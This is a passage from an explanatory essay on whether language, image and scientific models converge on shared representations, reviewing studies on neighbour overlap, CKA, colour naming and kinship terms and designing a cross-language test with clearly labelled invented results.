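| Same content, different languages | Same language, different cultures | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As similar as the seed baseline | Less similar | Content affects the representations more than language does |
| Less similar | As similar as the seed baseline | Vocabulary or grammar affects them more than content does |
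| Less similar | Less similar | Both affect them |
| As similar as the seed baseline | As similar as the seed baseline | Neither has a detectable effect |

The last result would most favour universality, though the models' shared design or writing habits common to both groups could still explain it. In the third case, the sizes of the differences would matter. Suppose the seed baseline for CKA is 0.95, models that differ only in language score 0.90, and models that differ only in content score 0.75. Changing the content would then lower similarity by 0.20, four times as much as changing the language.

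Translation is the main practical difficulty, because translated text differs from text originally written in the same language. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models on web text that a larger model had translated from 24 languages. None predicted ordinary English as well as a model trained on original English. Models whose source languages had similar grammar were better at predicting each other's training text, so the source language seems to leave traces in the translation. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) found that models trained on machine-translated text did worse than those trained on native text at tasks that require cultural nuance, such as detecting toxic language. Missing cultural content or poor translation could explain this.

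One remedy is to train both models on translations, such as English translated from Chinese and English translated from French, so that neither has the advantage of original writing. The translations would still vary in quality, and in Kunz's study translation quality strongly predicted how well a model handled ordinary English.

#### What researchers have tried

No published study seems to have trained all four models and compared their representations, but several have carried out parts of the design. Kunz's models represent different cultures in one language, although the study measured prediction and grammar instead of concepts. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained English models on equal numbers of tokens of news from Africa, America, Asia or Europe. Every model predicted news from its own continent better than news from the others. This shows that the writers'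 location matters even when the language stays the same, but the study did not compare the models' internal representations.

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared representations learned from two Chinese-language sources. It used the same algorithm to train word vectors on Wikipedia and on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and examined whether words such as "democracy" lay closer to positive words such as "stability" or negative ones such as "chaos". The method could easily be extended to translated text.

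*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) has the kind of corpus needed to train models on the same content in different languages: whole documents in both English and French. Each model in the paper was trained on both languages, so the two-by-two design would need separate models for the English and French halves.

Other researchers have tried to separate language from culture in models that had already learned both. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied the language of a prompt and whether it named the user's country. When the prompts named the same country, Claude gave more collectivist answers in that country's language than in English. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translated models' answers into English and found that their cultural context still depended on the language of the question. *Isolating Culture Neurons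 in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a culture regardless of language. These studies can show how a trained model connects a language with a culture, but not whether the connection came from the words or the content of its training text.

Much of the material for a full test already exists. Kunz's models are public, and their training text comes from a collection that pairs web pages in many languages with English translations. A researcher could, for example, train an Arabic model on the original pages behind one of the English models and use ordinary English web text for the third corpus. They might have to create only the fourth corpus, by translating English web text into Arabic. Training several seeds of each model would take fairly little compute at the size Kunz used, 125 million parameters and at most one gigabyte of text.

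## Comparing language models with models of images and other non-linguistic data

A language model trained only on text and an image model trained only on pictures share no training documents. If they still represent the same things in similar ways, shared text can't be the cause. That rules out translated pages, stray English text and shared encyclopaedias, which complicate every comparison between languages. Shared design is also a weaker explanation, because predicting words and comparing pictures are different objectives.

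The argument rules out shared text but not every kind of shared input. People choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and they may make both choices in the same way. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on where the images come from.

### Photographs and their captions

Image models and language models take different inputs, so researchers compare them on captioned pictures and treat each picture and its caption as one item. In the experiment that started this debate, Huh and colleagues gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They then measured neighbour overlap, which here means the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that an image model and a language model had in common.

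Agreement with the image models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted web text. However, the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences.

CLIP, an image model trained on pictures together with text, had higher agreement with the language models than the other image models did. Its agreement fell after further training to sort pictures into ImageNet categories. Training an image model on text therefore seems to raise agreement, although CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other models. Scores from models such as DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without captions or labels, are more informative.

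Huh and colleagues also used a language model to shorten detailed descriptions of pictures to various lengths. The language models' representations matched the image models' more closely when the descriptions were longer. This is expected if the match depends on how much both inputs reveal about the same scene. But a detailed description also records what its writer noticed, which is often what the photographer wanted to show.

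### Colours in text, pictures and perception

Colours allow a comparison of images, text and human perception, because researchers have measured how different colours look to people. For images, Huh and colleagues sampled pixels from the small photographs of CIFAR-10, counted how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other, and calculated the PMI of each pair. This required no trained model. For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and took the vectors from RoBERTa and a related model. For perception, they used CIELAB, a colour scale on which equal distances are meant to look equally different, and placed each word at the average of the colours that 51 people had used it for.

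Huh and colleagues then arranged the colours from the pictures and the text in three dimensions, preserving the distances as well as possible, and rotated and scaled the results to fit the perceptual scale. All the arrangements looked roughly alike. However, they show the match in a plot but give no score, and the comparison uses only 20 words.

The result is good evidence that text can convey more than how its writers tend to mention things, but weaker evidence about what the world is like independently of human perception. The wavelengths of light run in a line from red to violet, but people see colours as a circle in which purple joins the two ends. A text model that places purple between red and blue has therefore learned something about human colour vision. The photographs aren't independent of human vision either, because cameras record three colour channels chosen to suit it.

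### From a thousand pictures to millions

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. Two models could then choose the same neighbour for lack of alternatives. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the same 1,024 pictures but letting the models choose neighbours from much larger collections. These are the scores for DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters:

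| Pictures to choose from | Overlap of the ten nearest | Overlap of the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When there are more candidates, each model finds closer neighbours, but the two models find different ones. For a captioned photograph of a car, the image model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. Both choices are sensible, but they count as a mismatch.

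Several checks support the result. Two language models of different sizes chose the same nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time, however large the collection, and two versions of DINOv2 did so 35% to 45% of the time. Rewriting the captions at about 500 words each raised the overlap between text and images but did not stop it from falling as the collection grew. The same happened with other pairs of models, and with language models paired with a video model and an audio model, on collections of up to 100,000 items.

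An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million pictures is still thousands of times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every scale, so an overlap of about 1% shows partial agreement rather than convergence. When they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten pictures, the overlap hardly changed as the collection grew. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories, which they would expect of models trained on overlapping internet data.

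#### The reply about scale

*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the fall at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours. In a sample of 1,000 people from a large country, the ten who live nearest to any one person are probably from the same region as that person. In a sample of 15 million, they probably live on the same street. If two address lists gave the same regions but different streets, they would match well in the small sample and badly in the large one, although neither list had changed.

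The paper measured this on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. With k = 10, the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed close to stable. The rate of the fall depended on which models the researchers compared:

| Models compared | Typical change in overlap when the collection doubles |
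|---|---|
| Two language models trained from different seeds | −1% |
| Two image models | −14% |
| An image model and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated representations | −50% |

The reply explains why scores from collections of different sizes aren't comparable at a fixed k. The original 0.16 was a reasonable measure of agreement on each picture's nearest 1%. The reply does not restore agreement on fine detail, since text and image models lost overlap faster than two image models did. Collection size also matters for Gröger and colleagues' finding that agreement on near neighbours survives calibration. They too used 1,024 pictures, so their "near" neighbours are near only in a broad sense.

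### The same category but a different picture

Researchers can use ImageNet's category labels to check whether the models' chosen neighbours are bad or merely different. In an earlier version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues took one picture from each of 1,000 categories and used each model to find its nearest neighbour in a collection with 49 pictures per category. The language model processed captions written by Google's Gemini, averaging about 980 words each.

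DINOv2 chose a picture from the right category 46.1% of the time and OpenLLaMA 58.0% of the time, but they chose the same picture only about 11% of the time. With one picture per category to choose from, they agreed 23.1% of the time but were both right only 11.7% of the time, so they often agreed on a wrong answer, such as matching a bookshop with a library.

If the two models always agreed on the category and then chose at random among its 49 pictures, they would choose the same picture only 2% of the time. The observed rate is 11%, so some of their agreement must concern details within categories.

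The revised version of the paper uses a rank correlation to compare the models' complete tables of distances. By this measure, agreement between text and image models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between good image models. It reached 83% to 92% when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions of greatest variation. Longer captions improved agreement up to about 100 to 250 words and little after that, so a lack of detail in the captions is probably not the main obstacle.

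Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it. But when they calculated the rank correlation within each category, it reached 77% to 85% of the level for image models, which fits poorly with the idea that the models disagree mostly on fine detail.

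### Several captions for one picture

The original experiment gave each picture one caption, though a picture or caption can have many good matches. When Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 generated captions per picture, or 12 generated pictures per caption, neighbour overlap fell. It also fell with real examples from Wikipedia, where about a quarter of the pictures have more than one caption.

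This fall in the score is little evidence about the models, because duplicate images can cause it. If a collection contains 12 pictures of the same scene, a picture's nearest neighbours will mostly be the other 11, while its caption's neighbours must be captions of other scenes. The revised paper treats this as a limitation of the score. A version of the score that grouped the duplicates and used a fixed radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours stayed stable.

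### Whether newer language models agree more

Huh and colleagues predicted that better language models would agree more with image models. To check, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 language models in the original study and used it to predict how well 36 newer ones would agree with the image model DINOv2. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than guessing the newer models' average every time, and negative if they are worse.

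Whether the trend continued depended on the measure of a language model's ability. For tests of predicting text and of common sense, R² was 0.49 and 0.30, so the trend partly continued. For tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, R² was between −0.58 and −1.75. Newer models scored higher on these tests without agreeing more with DINOv2.

Part of the explanation may be that developers now improve reasoning through extra training that has little to do with describing the world. However, leaving out the models with such training did not restore the trend. The image model may also set the limit. The researchers tried four sizes of DINOv2 but did not improve the image and language models together, which the original hypothesis would require.

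### How human choices re-enter

In the first country, 5% of the sheep are black, but 61% of the colour mentions are of black sheep. If visitors find black sheep as remarkable as writers do, and photograph 60% of the black ones but only 2% of the white ones, black sheep will make up 61% of the photographs too. A model trained on the photographs and a model trained on the text would then give almost the same proportion of black sheep, although they had no text in common, and both would be wrong. A camera above a farm gate that recorded every passing sheep would give the correct figure of 5%.

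Collecting a dataset involves a second round of choices. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, so a model trained to recognise them learns distinctions found in English. Models trained without labels can also inherit some of these distinctions. Meta's researchers assembled much of DINOv2's training set by searching the web for pictures that resembled those in existing collections, including ImageNet. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related influence on model design, since researchers often want AI systems to resemble people and may select designs that do.

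People also shaped the test items, either directly or through models trained on human data. The Wikipedia pairs contain only pictures that an editor chose to include and caption. The collection of 15 million came from LAION-400M, which excludes pictures with low CLIP similarity to their text. Gemini, which wrote the long captions for ImageNet, was trained on both text and images.

Similarity between models on one dataset also may not carry over to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examines whether commonly used datasets could explain apparent convergence. It found that a model's training objective strongly affected how consistent its similarity to other models was across image datasets. A similarity score from a single dataset is therefore weak evidence for a general claim.

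Comparisons between human brains have the same problem. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who each saw mostly pictures that no one else in the study saw. They found rotations that map one person's brain responses onto another's, without using pairs of responses to the same picture. When they tested the rotations on 515 held-out pictures that everyone had seen, the closest response in the other person was to the same picture 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The brains shared no training text, but the people belonged to one species, and all the pictures came from one collection of photographs.

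### Data that people select less

Some kinds of data leave much less to human choice. This is a rough ranking, from the most human selection to the least:

| Data | Human choices that remain |
|---|---|
| Web photographs | What to photograph, post, caption and collect |
| 3D scans | Which objects to scan, many of which people made |
| Head-mounted video | Where the wearer goes and looks |
| Molecules and materials | Which structures to study and how to simulate them |
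| Satellite images | Which wavelengths to record and how to process them |
| Telescope surveys | Where to point the telescope and what to catalogue |

The order could differ for a particular dataset. Molecules, for example, have little to do with everyday culture, but simulations of them depend heavily on scientific theory. Satellite images cover dull places as well as famous ones, but much of what they show is farms and cities.

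Published comparisons with language models are scarce or missing for head-mounted video and satellite images. Head-mounted video would be a useful test because it records blank walls and kitchen floors as well as things worth photographing. For 3D data, Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hadgi and colleagues, which found that models trained only on 3D shapes agreed less with text models unless the researchers first selected suitable parts of the vectors. Huh and colleagues had not seen the same convergence in robotics, and suggested that expensive, slow hardware limits the training data.

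### Galaxies

A survey telescope records everything bright enough in its part of the sky, whether or not anyone finds it interesting. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann et al., 2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxy images from three surveys. One survey used the James Webb Space Telescope, which records infrared light, and the other two recorded mainly visible light from the ground. The study also used spectra, which show how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength but not what shape it has.

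They tested whether simple linear predictors could estimate physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass and star formation rate, from the models' vectors. Larger models generally did better, with rank correlations of 0.51 for the Webb images and 0.59 for one of the ground-based surveys. Models whose vectors better predicted these properties also had higher neighbour overlap, including between spectra and images. CKA showed no such relation. They calibrated both scores against shuffled pairs.

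This is weaker evidence for the world-structure explanation than it appears, even though galaxies exist independently of human culture, because most of the models had never trained on galaxies. They had learned from everyday pictures, in some cases with text, and the researchers applied them to galaxy images without further training. When one such model places the same galaxies near each other in two surveys, it may be using general visual properties such as size and brightness. These are real properties of the images, but the agreement does not show that two models discovered them separately.

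The spectrum model, Specformer, comes closer to an independent test because it was never trained on everyday pictures. However, the paper lists its training as contrastive. If its developers trained it to match spectra with images of the same galaxies, that training would produce some of the agreement, as it does between CLIP and text.

The larger, more capable models in the DINOv3 family, which had all learned from one teacher model, were an exception to the general trend. They agreed more with the teacher but less with the average of the other models, which resembles the effect of distillation.

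*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) points out that telescope optics and detectors also distort the signal, and that astronomers then calibrate it and may apply further models when they compile a catalogue. The paper therefore distinguishes geometric alignment, where two representations place the same galaxies near each other, from scientific alignment, where one predictor of a physical quantity, such as mass, works on both. Scientific alignment is the stricter test, because two models could group galaxies alike but relate those groups to mass differently.

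### Molecules, materials and proteins

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) is the largest comparison outside everyday images, covering 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, while others take the 3D positions of its atoms. The main score was a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours.

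The representations of small molecules in string models and 3D models had higher similarity scores than any Huh and colleagues had found between language and image models. For proteins, the similarity between sequence models and 3D structure models was nearly twice that of the best string and 3D pairs for small molecules. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

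These models' inputs differ less than they appear to. A string such as CCO specifies which atoms a molecule contains and how they are connected. Edamadaka and colleagues note that the string captures most of the relevant information for the small molecules they tested, whose shapes were close to the most stable ones. For these molecules, a string and a set of coordinates encode nearly the same facts, whereas a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph. Comparisons of protein models face a biological version of Galton's problem. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to have similar sequences and structures, so two models could agree simply by grouping proteins into families.

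Shared training data also affects how similar these models are. The trend towards the best model was clearest on materials from OMat24, a dataset that most of the 3D models had trained on. In a family tree of all the models, arranged by similarity, training data influenced the grouping more than architecture did. A MACE model trained on small molecules was unlike nearly all the 3D models trained on materials, including another MACE with a very similar design. The energies in such datasets also usually come from approximate simulations, so models can learn the same simulation errors as well as the same physics.

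A similar trend appeared on small molecules unlike the materials models' training data, although the researchers had to use a different score to measure it. On another collection of larger and more varied molecules, nearly all the materials models produced representations that carried little information. The overall arrangement of the molecules became more alike across models, but the models agreed less about which molecules were near neighbours. Models can therefore look more similar because they have all failed in the same way. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet encode "truly universal structure".

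Most of these comparisons are between scientific models, so they show little about what language models learn from text. But Edamadaka and colleagues also gave general language models molecules written as strings. The language models' representations aligned with those of the 3D models about as well as those of specialised string models did. This is the closest comparison so far between models trained on web text and models of physical structure. However, the strings encode the molecular structure, and the language models' training data probably included many of them in chemistry texts.

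### Social and moral concepts

If an image model trained without any text had representations of sheep, chairs and mountains that perfectly matched a language model's, this would be strong evidence that physical objects have a structure that models can learn from very different data. It would not show that models' representations of justice, consent or cruelty must also match.

Physical objects constrain photographs and written descriptions in the same way. A sheep has a shape and a colour whatever anyone thinks of it, and a camera can record both. But a piece of paper is money, or a ceremony a wedding, because people treat it as such. A photograph of two people shaking hands could show a greeting, a sale or a promise. An image model might learn to recognise the handshake without learning anything about what the promise obliges them to do.

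Huh and colleagues discuss a reviewer's counterexample, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write, though it is unclear what picture would convey it. The tests described above mostly avoid this difficulty because they use things that people can photograph and caption. A high score on such items therefore isn't evidence about concepts they leave out, and models of galaxies or molecules have no representation of these concepts to compare.

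The data least shaped by human selection are therefore the least useful for testing moral concepts. Video of people helping, punishing or sharing with one another would be more relevant, but it would show one community's behaviour. The representations of a model trained on it could match a language model's because all people share certain moral concepts, or because the video and the text came from the same culture. To separate these possibilities, researchers would again have to compare communities that had little contact with each other.

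## Designing a study that could tell the explanations apart

One study can combine separate languages, controlled training and non-linguistic data, each of which removes something that models usually share. Its value depends heavily on the concepts it tests. All three explanations predict that two models will place *dog* closer to *wolf* than to *Tuesday*, so a test made up only of such items can't distinguish them. It also needs concepts that languages divide up differently, such as kinds of uncle or shades of blue.

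### Colour words in 110 unwritten languages

The most systematic human evidence is on colour. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that every language takes its basic colour words from the same eleven categories. Critics objected that Berlin and Kay had studied only 20 languages, most of them written, and often through a single speaker who lived near San Francisco and knew English. In *World Color Survey*, Kay and Cook describe the larger study that followed. Fieldworkers showed 330 coloured chips, one at a time, to speakers of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families and asked them to name the colour of each. On average, 24 people took part per language.

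In *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, Kay and Regier (2003) located the centre of each colour word and measured how close it was to the nearest word in every other language. For comparison, they randomly rotated each language's words around the colour circle, 1,000 times. The real words clustered more tightly than in any of the rotated versions, and tended to do so near the centres of English colour words.

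Most of the surveyed languages have one word for both green and blue. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* reports that Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one word for most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another for parts of green, yellow and orange. Kay and Regier cite experiments in which Berinmo speakers distinguished remembered colours better across a Berinmo boundary than across an English one. The centres of colour categories thus tend to vary less across languages than their number or boundaries do.

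The agreement may come from human minds rather than the world outside them. Kay and Cook describe a simulation in which imaginary speakers started with the human ability to tell colours apart and developed naming systems much like the surveyed ones. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) explains many other shared features of word meanings by pressures for words to be easy to learn and efficient for communication. A language model could pick up such regularities from human text, so even a concept found in every language may reflect human minds more than the world.

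### Shared and varying word meanings

Studies of other words have reached conflicting conclusions about the influence of culture. In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* (2015), Youn, Sutton and colleagues used dictionaries of 81 languages to find words with several meanings, such as the Lakhota word "wi", which covers both sun and moon. They started from 22 meanings related to the sky and landscape, grouped the languages by region, climate and literary tradition, and built a tree of related meanings for each group. In every group, sea and salt were closer to each other than to sun. They found no significant influence from culture or environment.

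However, the trees matched only loosely. The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed about which two meanings were closest in 56% of all possible trios, compared with an average of 67% for randomly labelled trees. Resampling the languages produced differences just as large, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture.

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) found such an effect when they compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. For each word, they took its 100 nearest neighbours and correlated their closeness to the word with their translations' closeness to the word's translation in the other language. Two sets of English vectors trained on different text had an average alignment of 0.53, which indicates how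 high a score to expect.

| Words | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Number words, time words and common kinship terms | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| "Food" | 0.42 |
| "Dog" | 0.37 |
| "Sad" | 0.32 |
| "Water" | 0.28 |
| "Move" | 0.14 |
| "Feather", "branch" | 0.12 |

The best-aligned words belong to tightly organised systems, some of which people invented, such as counting in tens and the twelve-month calendar, so high alignment is not a sign that a concept comes from nature. Alignment was also higher between societies that were more similar on 92 non-linguistic traits, even after the researchers controlled for geography and the languages' history.

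The conflict with Youn and colleagues seems to come mostly from the method. When Thompson and colleagues measured alignment by shared word meanings instead of vectors, they found no significant effect of culture either. That measure also predicted less accurately how closely people judged translations to match. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) applied vectors to the same 22 words as Youn and colleagues and found that 20 of them had more similar meanings in languages spoken closer together.

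Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete words aligned better than abstract ones, while Thompson and colleagues found no difference. Lewis and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to their larger set of words and to comparing all words instead of only near neighbours. Given this conflict, it isn't safe to assume that languages agree on a concept's meaning because it is concrete when choosing test concepts.

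Vectors trained on Wikipedia bring back the problem the study is meant to solve, because speakers of culturally similar languages may translate more of each other's articles. The problem is worse in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026), which used two models, each trained on many languages together. Across 81 languages, relations among "socio-cultural" concepts matched better than those among concepts of nature and motion. But the socio-cultural group includes numerals, colours and time words, and both matches were weak, with correlations of about 0.13 and 0.08 in one model and 0.08 and 0.02 in the other. Wang and colleagues did not compare the results with speakers' judgements.

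In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic concepts on 13 dimensions, such as colour, smell and emotion. A pattern common to all the participants accounted for 66% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between languages for only 4%. But these dimensions are broad, so English and Russian speakers could both rate the sky as strongly related to colour and still divide blue differently.

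### Choosing the concepts

The study needs one set of concepts for which the chosen languages draw the same distinctions and another for which they draw different ones. Researchers should choose both sets using dictionaries and human judgements, because using word vectors would select the concepts on which models already agree.

Kinship is a good source of concepts that vary across languages. *Predictive Structure Emerges During the Generalisation of Kin Terms to New Referents* gives the example of "uncle", for which Hindi has separate words for a mother's brother, a father's older brother and a father's younger brother. In Hawaiian, one word covers all of these relatives and the father. *Kinbank*, a database of kinship terms from 1,229 languages, would supply many more cases.

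Words for body parts also vary. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024), in *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, found that 322 of 1,028 language varieties use one word for foot and leg, and 255 use one word for hand and arm. Emotion words are harder to use because the differences are subtler. *Beyond English* reports that words for anger are closer to envy in one language family of the Caucasus, and closer to pride in the Austronesian languages.

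If the researchers choose 200 concepts of each type, they should match the sets for word frequency, sentence length and number of meanings, since models may agree less on rare or ambiguous words for reasons unrelated to culture. Instead of translating test sentences, they can ask native speakers of each language to write about the same family tree, coloured chip or picture. A sentence about a mother's brother should then use the language's ordinary word for him ("uncle" in English), with enough context to show which uncle it means.

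### Choosing the languages, text and models

English, Russian, Hindi and Chinese would suit this study. Hindi and Chinese have separate everyday words for the three kinds of uncle, while English and Russian each use one. But Hindi is related to English and Russian, not to Chinese, and Zhou and colleagues found that Hindi and Chinese models were among the least similar pairs. If the Hindi and Chinese models still arranged the three kinds of uncle similarly, vocabulary would be a better explanation than general similarity between the languages.

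English and Russian can be compared in both directions because each makes some distinctions more finely than the other. Russian divides blue more finely, but *Lexibank, a public repository of standardized wordlists* notes that the Russian word "ruka" can mean either hand or arm. A difference between the models therefore can't simply be due to one language having more words. The ratings by Fu and colleagues cover all four languages, so researchers could also check whether the models disagree where speakers do.

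The four languages are still a narrow sample, and their speakers have had a lot of contact with each other. The unwritten languages of the World Color Survey would be more informative, but they have too little text to train a model.

The training text should have been written originally in each language, such as local news, fiction and forum posts from before 2022. Researchers should remove passages with close equivalents in the other languages and keep the mix of genres similar across languages. They should then train three models per language, each with a different seed and different documents. Two models of the same language will share a language and a culture but no documents, so their similarity shows how much agreement is possible with this amount of text.

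All 12 models have the same architecture. As controls, the researchers test untrained copies and train one extra model per language with a different architecture.

For the non-linguistic comparison, an image model could learn from unlabeled photographs that fixed cameras take of streets, farms and coasts at set times. People would choose where to put the cameras but not what to photograph each time. This comparison can include animals, landscapes and body parts, but not kinship, which photographs don't show.

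### Writing down the predictions

Before training, the researchers should fix the test items, the layer and the main similarity score, here CKA, and decide what will count as high agreement. They should also write down what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause:

| Explanation | Agreed concepts | Varying concepts | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-structure | High agreement between all languages | Also high, because the relatives and the shades of blue are the same everywhere | The structure that languages share also appears in the image model |
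| Shared-input | Low, because the models share little text | Low | Agreement rises when the researchers add shared or translated text |
| Shared-design | High | About as high | Agreement appears in untrained models or falls when the architecture changes |

In a weaker form of the world-structure explanation, the world's structure determines some distinctions and convention determines the rest. If this is right, agreement should be high on the agreed concepts and lower on the varying ones. Human perception and needs could produce the same pattern, so the study also needs the image model.

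### Working through invented results

All the results in this example are invented. Twelve models form 66 pairs, 12 within a language and 54 across languages. Those 54 comparisons cover only six pairs of languages, and models of the same language are not independent evidence.

Suppose agreement is lower on the varying concepts in all 54 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent coin flips, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 1 in 18 quadrillion. Counting the six language pairs instead gives 1 in 64, and even that overstates the evidence because each language appears in three pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers should therefore average the nine comparisons within each language pair before testing. Extra seeds would make the six averages more precise, but only extra languages would add pairs, with eight languages giving 28.

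Suppose the average scores are as follows, with the same shuffled and same-language scores for both sets of concepts:

| Comparison | CKA | Share of possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled items | 0.15 | 0% |
| Different languages, varying concepts | 0.45 | 46% |
| Different languages, agreed concepts | 0.70 | 85% |
| Same language, different documents | 0.80 | 100% |

The last column is calculated as

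(score across languages − shuffled score) / (same-language score − shuffled score)

For the agreed concepts, this is 0.55/0.65, or 85%. For the varying concepts, it is 0.30/0.65, or 46%.

If the untrained models score close to the shuffled baseline, these results would suggest that models can learn most of the same arrangement of the agreed concepts without sharing documents or a language. They would also suggest that what a model learns depends partly on the language or culture of its text, because more than half of the possible agreement is missing on the varying concepts. Separating the effects of language and culture would require the two-by-two design with translated corpora.

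The 85% would not show that the agreed structure comes from the world. If writers in all four languages find black sheep more remarkable than white ones, all 12 models could make the same mistake. To check for this, researchers can average the similarity tables of three models from different languages, which should weaken whatever is peculiar to one language, and compare the result with the image model's table. As a control, they do the same with three models of one language, since averaging also reduces random variation. If the CKA with the image model were, for example, 0.33 for the one-language average and 0.42 for the mixed average, the structure that languages share would be closer to what the cameras recorded than any one language's structure is. That would favour the world-structure explanation for things a camera can see.

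#### Results that would change the conclusion

Several other results would weaken or reverse the mixed conclusion:

- **Same-language models agree poorly on the varying concepts.** If their score on these were 0.50 instead of 0.80, a score of 0.45 across languages would be 86% of the possible agreement. The apparent effect of language would be gone.
- **Untrained models also agree.** If they scored 0.65 on the agreed concepts, most of the 0.70 could come from the models' design or the form of the sentences.
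- **Agreement is high on both sets.** A score of 0.72 on the varying concepts would be 88% of what is possible. This would favour the stronger world-structure explanation, provided that the agreement also survived a change of architecture and the researchers found no hidden translations in the training text.
- **Agreement is low on both sets.** A score of 0.40 on the agreed concepts would be only 38% of what is possible. Much of the agreement between web-trained models would then probably depend on shared text or a shared language.

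The researchers could test the effect of shared text by training another 12 models, with a third of each corpus replaced by translations of the same English documents. If agreement on concepts that the languages divide differently rose from 0.45 to 0.70, translated text would be enough to make the models' representations of those concepts look nearly universal. Earlier evidence from web-trained models would then be much weaker.

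### Judging a published claim

Few published studies will have all these parts. These questions help to show how much a particular study can support:

1. What do the training sets share: documents, sources, translations, a language or a culture?
2. Do the test items include concepts on which languages differ, and did the researchers choose them without using model vectors?
3. Did native speakers write the test sentences, or did someone translate them from English?
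4. Is the agreement higher than for shuffled items and untrained models, and how does it compare with agreement between models of the same language on the same items?
5. How many separate languages or datasets does the evidence cover, as opposed to pairs of models?
6. Did the researchers choose the layer and the score in advance, and do other scores give the same result?
7. What result would have counted against the claim?

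The wording of a conclusion should match the design. From weakest to strongest, these sentences claim only what each design can support, assuming that the results are clear and the controls succeed:

1. **Models trained on overlapping web text:** "These models represent the tested items more similarly than chance or their design would explain, but the similarity may come from their shared training data."
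2. **Models trained on separate, original text in several languages:** "These models represent the tested concepts similarly without sharing documents or a language, though their training texts may still reflect common human habits and experiences."
3. **The same models compared with an image model trained on pictures that people did not individually select:** "For the visible things we tested, part of the structure shared across languages also appears in images, so it probably reflects the things themselves and not only how people write about them."
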